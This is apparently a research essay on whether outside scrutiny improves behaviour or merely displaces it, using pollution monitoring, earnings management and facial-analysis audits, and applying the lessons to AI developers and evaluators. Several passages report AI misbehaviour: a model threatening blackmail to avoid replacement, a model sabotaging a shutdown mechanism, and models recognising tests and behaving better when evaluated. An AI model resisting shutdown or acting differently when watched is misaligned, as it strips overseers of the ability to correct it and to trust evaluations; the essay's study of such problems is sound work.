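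*Analyst Coverage and Real Earnings Management* (Irani and Oesch, 2014) measured manipulation of both accruals and real business decisions after 13 brokerage mergers that affected 1,266 companies. After companies lost an analyst, their accruals moved further from the expected level, by about 4.3% of assets or 9% of a standard deviation. Real manipulation fell by 9.5% of assets on a combined measure, mainly because companies spent more on items such as research, advertising and overheads. This implies that analysts improve a company's accounts but push its managers into worse business decisions, and a study of the accounts alone would find only the improvement.

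The spending result could also reflect waste, since overheads include it, and Chen and colleagues found that chief executives' pay rose after the same kind of loss. *The Real Effects of Financial Shocks* also found that these companies invested less, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that managers felt free to think long-term. However, Irani and Oesch found larger effects at companies that had only just reported a profit, which had the most reason to manipulate their results.

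Pollution rules show that displacement can cancel out much of an improvement. The US Clean Air Act regulates air pollution more strictly in some counties than in others. *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution* (Gibson, 2019) found that regulated plants' water emissions rose by 105% and their ratio of water to air emissions by 177%. These figures imply that air emissions fell by about a quarter (2.05 ÷ 2.77 ≈ 0.74), so a study that measured only air emissions would have judged the regulation a success. An earlier draft (Gibson, 2016) estimated that air emissions also rose by 13% at the same firms' unregulated plants, which offset 57% of the regulated firms' reductions. The regulated plants faced legal limits as well as closer attention, so scrutiny alone might cause less displacement.

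The nearest example in AI comes from facial analysis. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities. Earlier audits, including the Gender Shades follow-up, had published Microsoft's and Amazon's errors in guessing gender, but none had covered Clarifai or the task of guessing age.

| Accuracy gap between best and worst group (points) | Guessing gender | Guessing age |
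|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.47 |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 29.10 |
| Clarifai | 19.10 | 11.21 |

Results were worst for darker-skinned women in all six cases. Microsoft's gender gap amounts to one misclassified photograph out of 400, while its age gap is more than a hundred times as large.

This pattern could be displacement, but neglect is at least as likely. Nobody had measured the age gaps before the gender audits, so we can't tell whether they had widened. Age is also harder to predict than gender. Microsoft's product came within eight years of the true age only 74% of the time, and Clarifai's only 55%, so Clarifai's smaller age gap is not a sign of greater care. Whether it was neglect or displacement matters for policy. If the companies neglected age, the audits did some good and no harm, but if they took engineers off age to fix gender, the audits helped some people partly by harming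 others.

### Good behaviour on inspection days

Hospital deaths fell during inspectors' visits and rose again afterwards, even though the inspectors came without warning. An organisation that knows the dates in advance can prepare for them. The EPA judges US counties partly by samples of airborne particles. To save money, it let about 600 sites take a sample only every sixth day, and it published the dates before each year began.

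*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare sampling days with the other five days. Particle pollution near these sites was 1.6% lower on sampling days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings were close to the legal limit, and almost vanished when the same county's air had been clean. There was no gap around sites that sampled every day, and the gap around other sites disappeared when they closed. Cities were also 10% more likely to issue warnings asking residents to pollute less on sampling days, so local governments probably helped to coordinate the reductions.

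A researcher who relied on the official samples would have overstated the benefit of monitoring roughly sixfold. If monitoring cut pollution by 1.6% on sampling days and had no effect on other days, the average reduction was

1.6% ÷ 6 ≈ 0.27%

Zou found evidence that when a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the former sampling days. This suggests that polluters had been cutting back on those days rather than postponing pollution to the next day. The air was slightly cleaner overall, but by much less than the samples indicated.

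An AI developer would have a similar opportunity if evaluators always examined its procedures in the two weeks before a major release. It could assign extra staff to review its agents' actions during those weeks, then return the staff to their usual work.

### Publishing less

A polluter can also avoid a bad reading by not measuring. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether air monitors tended to be off on days when the local government had forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on such days. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the United States, they found clusters of monitors with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. The missing samples would have made the air there look cleaner than it was.

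AI developers choose what to publish, so they could easily change how they appear without changing what they do. They may also publish less after seeing what happens to a rival that is open. Anthropic designed its blackmail test to leave Claude Opus 4 only two choices, accepting replacement or threatening to expose an engineer's affair. After the company published the results in May 2025, Goldman reports, there was a backlash on social media, where some people said the results made users distrust both the model and the company. Anthropic drew this criticism because it had run the test and published the results.

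This case shows that disclosure can hurt a developer, but not that this made anyone disclose less. Goldman's two examples of reticence, OpenAI's missing system card for GPT-4.1 and Google's late one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, came before the backlash. OpenAI had also just launched a website with some of its safety test results, and Anthropic continued to publish embarrassing findings, including its models' break-ins in 2026. Staying silent doesn't guarantee that a developer will avoid bad publicity either. In the week of the backlash, the research group Palisade announced that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism during its tests.

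Reviewers can reduce the penalty for openness by giving developers credit for it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* criticises Google DeepMind's argument in detail, but calls the company's decision to release its tests commendable and says that publication made the review possible.

Researchers could look for strategic silence by adapting the method used on the air monitors. They would run the same tests on every public model, including those whose developers had published no safety results. If the unreported models did worse, and this difference grew after scrutiny increased, developers were probably withholding bad news. If the unreported models did about as well as the others, a lack of staff or time would better explain the missing results.

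### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators and journalists depend on employees to explain what documents leave out. A company that makes its staff afraid to talk can therefore reduce scrutiny without withdrawing any formal access.

At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct that violated its rules on handling information. The company gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes OpenAI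 as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said a manager told him, without giving details or putting it in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three write that Wang had been given this access for recruiting and had asked for it to be removed, and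 that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. They also write that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

METR declined to comment, and outsiders can't tell which account is right. But whether the dismissals were justified doesn't settle whether they silenced anyone, because employees react to what they believe happened. Whichever account is right, dismissing the three researchers could have frightened their colleagues or led them to speak out more. The letter is weak evidence of fear among current staff, because its writers had already left and had a personal stake in the dispute.

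Later events are ambiguous too. Insiders still talked to Axios in November for its story about unreleased models, but we don't know how many would have talked without the dismissals. Employees who are now afraid to speak openly to evaluators might speak anonymously to reporters instead, so a chilling effect could produce more leaks.

A proper test would need the same measure at several developers before and after such an event. Evaluators could record what share of the employees they approach agree to a confidential interview. Public petitions offer a cruder baseline. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees had signed one calling for slowing frontier development. If organisers circulated a similar petition now and OpenAI's share of the signatures fell sharply, that would be consistent with fear, although staff might also have changed their minds. With only one treated developer,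 even a large fall would be hard to distinguish from chance.

### When appearances turn into practice

A public promise can be more than a change in appearance, because it gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to. In October the dismissed researchers cited Altman's September promise of employee-like access for evaluators, and warned that OpenAI might use their departure as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI replied that it was still committed to outside evaluators, and it included METR in the programme it announced in November. It also published protocols that cover discussions between employees and assessors.

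OpenAI seems to have kept its promise only in part. NPR found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had offered. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything, but judged that it fell short of the pledge. Critics could identify the shortfall because the pledge had been specific. Developers are also harder to hold to a promise if nobody saves the original wording, since they often weaken their safety frameworks without saying so.

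A narrow fix also has value. *Saving Face* tested Microsoft's product on different photographs from the original audit and found that it recognised the gender of darker-skinned women accurately, so the company had probably done more than memorise the test. However, the new photographs came from a public collection, and the company could have trained on some of them. People whom the old product misclassified were better off even if the age feature had not improved.

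Raji and colleagues also warn that a gender classifier can harm transgender people even when it performs well on a test like theirs, and that an audit rewarding accuracy may make such a product seem acceptable. Evaluators therefore need to decide whether a practice is worth improving before they publish a score for it.

### Up ten points, down six

Suppose evaluators begin to examine how well a developer tests its models for hacking ability, but nobody examines its tests for biological weapons. Suppose also that comparison developers' scores stay the same in both areas.

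| Invented figures | Score before | Score after | Staff before | Staff after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (watched) | 50 | 60 | 10 | 14 |
| Biological weapons (unwatched) | 50 | 44 | 10 | 8 |

A study that measured only hacking tests would report a gain of 10 points. A study that used biological weapons as the comparison subject within the same company would be even less accurate, reporting a gain of 10 − (−6) = 16 points, because it would count the 6-point loss on biological weapons as an extra gain on hacking.

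Whether the developer became safer depends on how much each subject matters. If hacking has weight w and biological weapons have weight 1 − w, then

net change = 10w − 6(1 − w) = 16w − 6

With equal weights, the net change is +2 points. It is negative if w, the weight on hacking, is below 0.375. For example, if biological weapons matter twice as much as hacking (w = 1/3), the developer has become slightly less safe. Researchers should choose the weights before they see the results.

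The staff numbers help explain the fall. The hacking team gained four people while the biological team lost two, and the total rose from 20 to 22. Scrutiny apparently led the developer to hire two people and move two others. If the total had stayed at 20, all four of the added hacking staff would have come from other teams. Headcounts are a crude measure, since the two who moved might have been the most experienced, so researchers should also ask for hours worked and computing used.

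The unwatched score needs its own comparison group. If biological testing had also fallen by six points at the other developers, perhaps because new models were harder to test, displacement would not explain the drop. The researcher should pick an unwatched subject that draws on the same staff, measure it before the shock, and keep the choice secret from the developers. Publishing the result draws scrutiny to that subject, so the next study will need a different one.

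### Surprise checks and second visits

Evaluators can compare announced checks with unannounced ones to find out whether a developer behaves well only when it expects a check. The EPA chose a fixed calendar for air sampling, partly because random dates would have cost more to administer. Sampling every day would have left counties no unmonitored days on which to pollute more, but it would have cost about $41,000 a year per site instead of $21,000. Random dates would have been a compromise, since a county that doesn't know the date has to keep its air clean all the time to be sure of a good reading.

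Evaluators can test a public AI model on random days through an ordinary customer account. Inside a company, they could ask to see a random sample of last month's records, such as decisions about which agent actions to review. The developer can't go back and do that work better, but it could withhold or alter records, so the evaluators should draw the sample themselves. If the company's reviewers checked 30% of agent actions during the week of an announced evaluation and 18% in randomly chosen earlier weeks, the usual rate is closer to 18%.

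Testing a model without warning its developer may not be enough, because AI models can sometimes recognise a test. A model might then behave better for the evaluator than for customers, even if its developer didn't know about the test. The evaluator's requests therefore have to resemble ordinary use.

Measuring again after attention has faded shows whether an improvement lasts, but a lasting improvement is stronger evidence of real change for some practices than for others. A developer that has retrained a model to refuse dangerous requests can leave the fix in place with little effort, so keeping it is weak evidence of the company's priorities. Reviewing agents' actions, by contrast, takes staff time every week. If the developer is still doing as much of it a year after the evaluators have left, and doesn't expect them back, the change is probably real.
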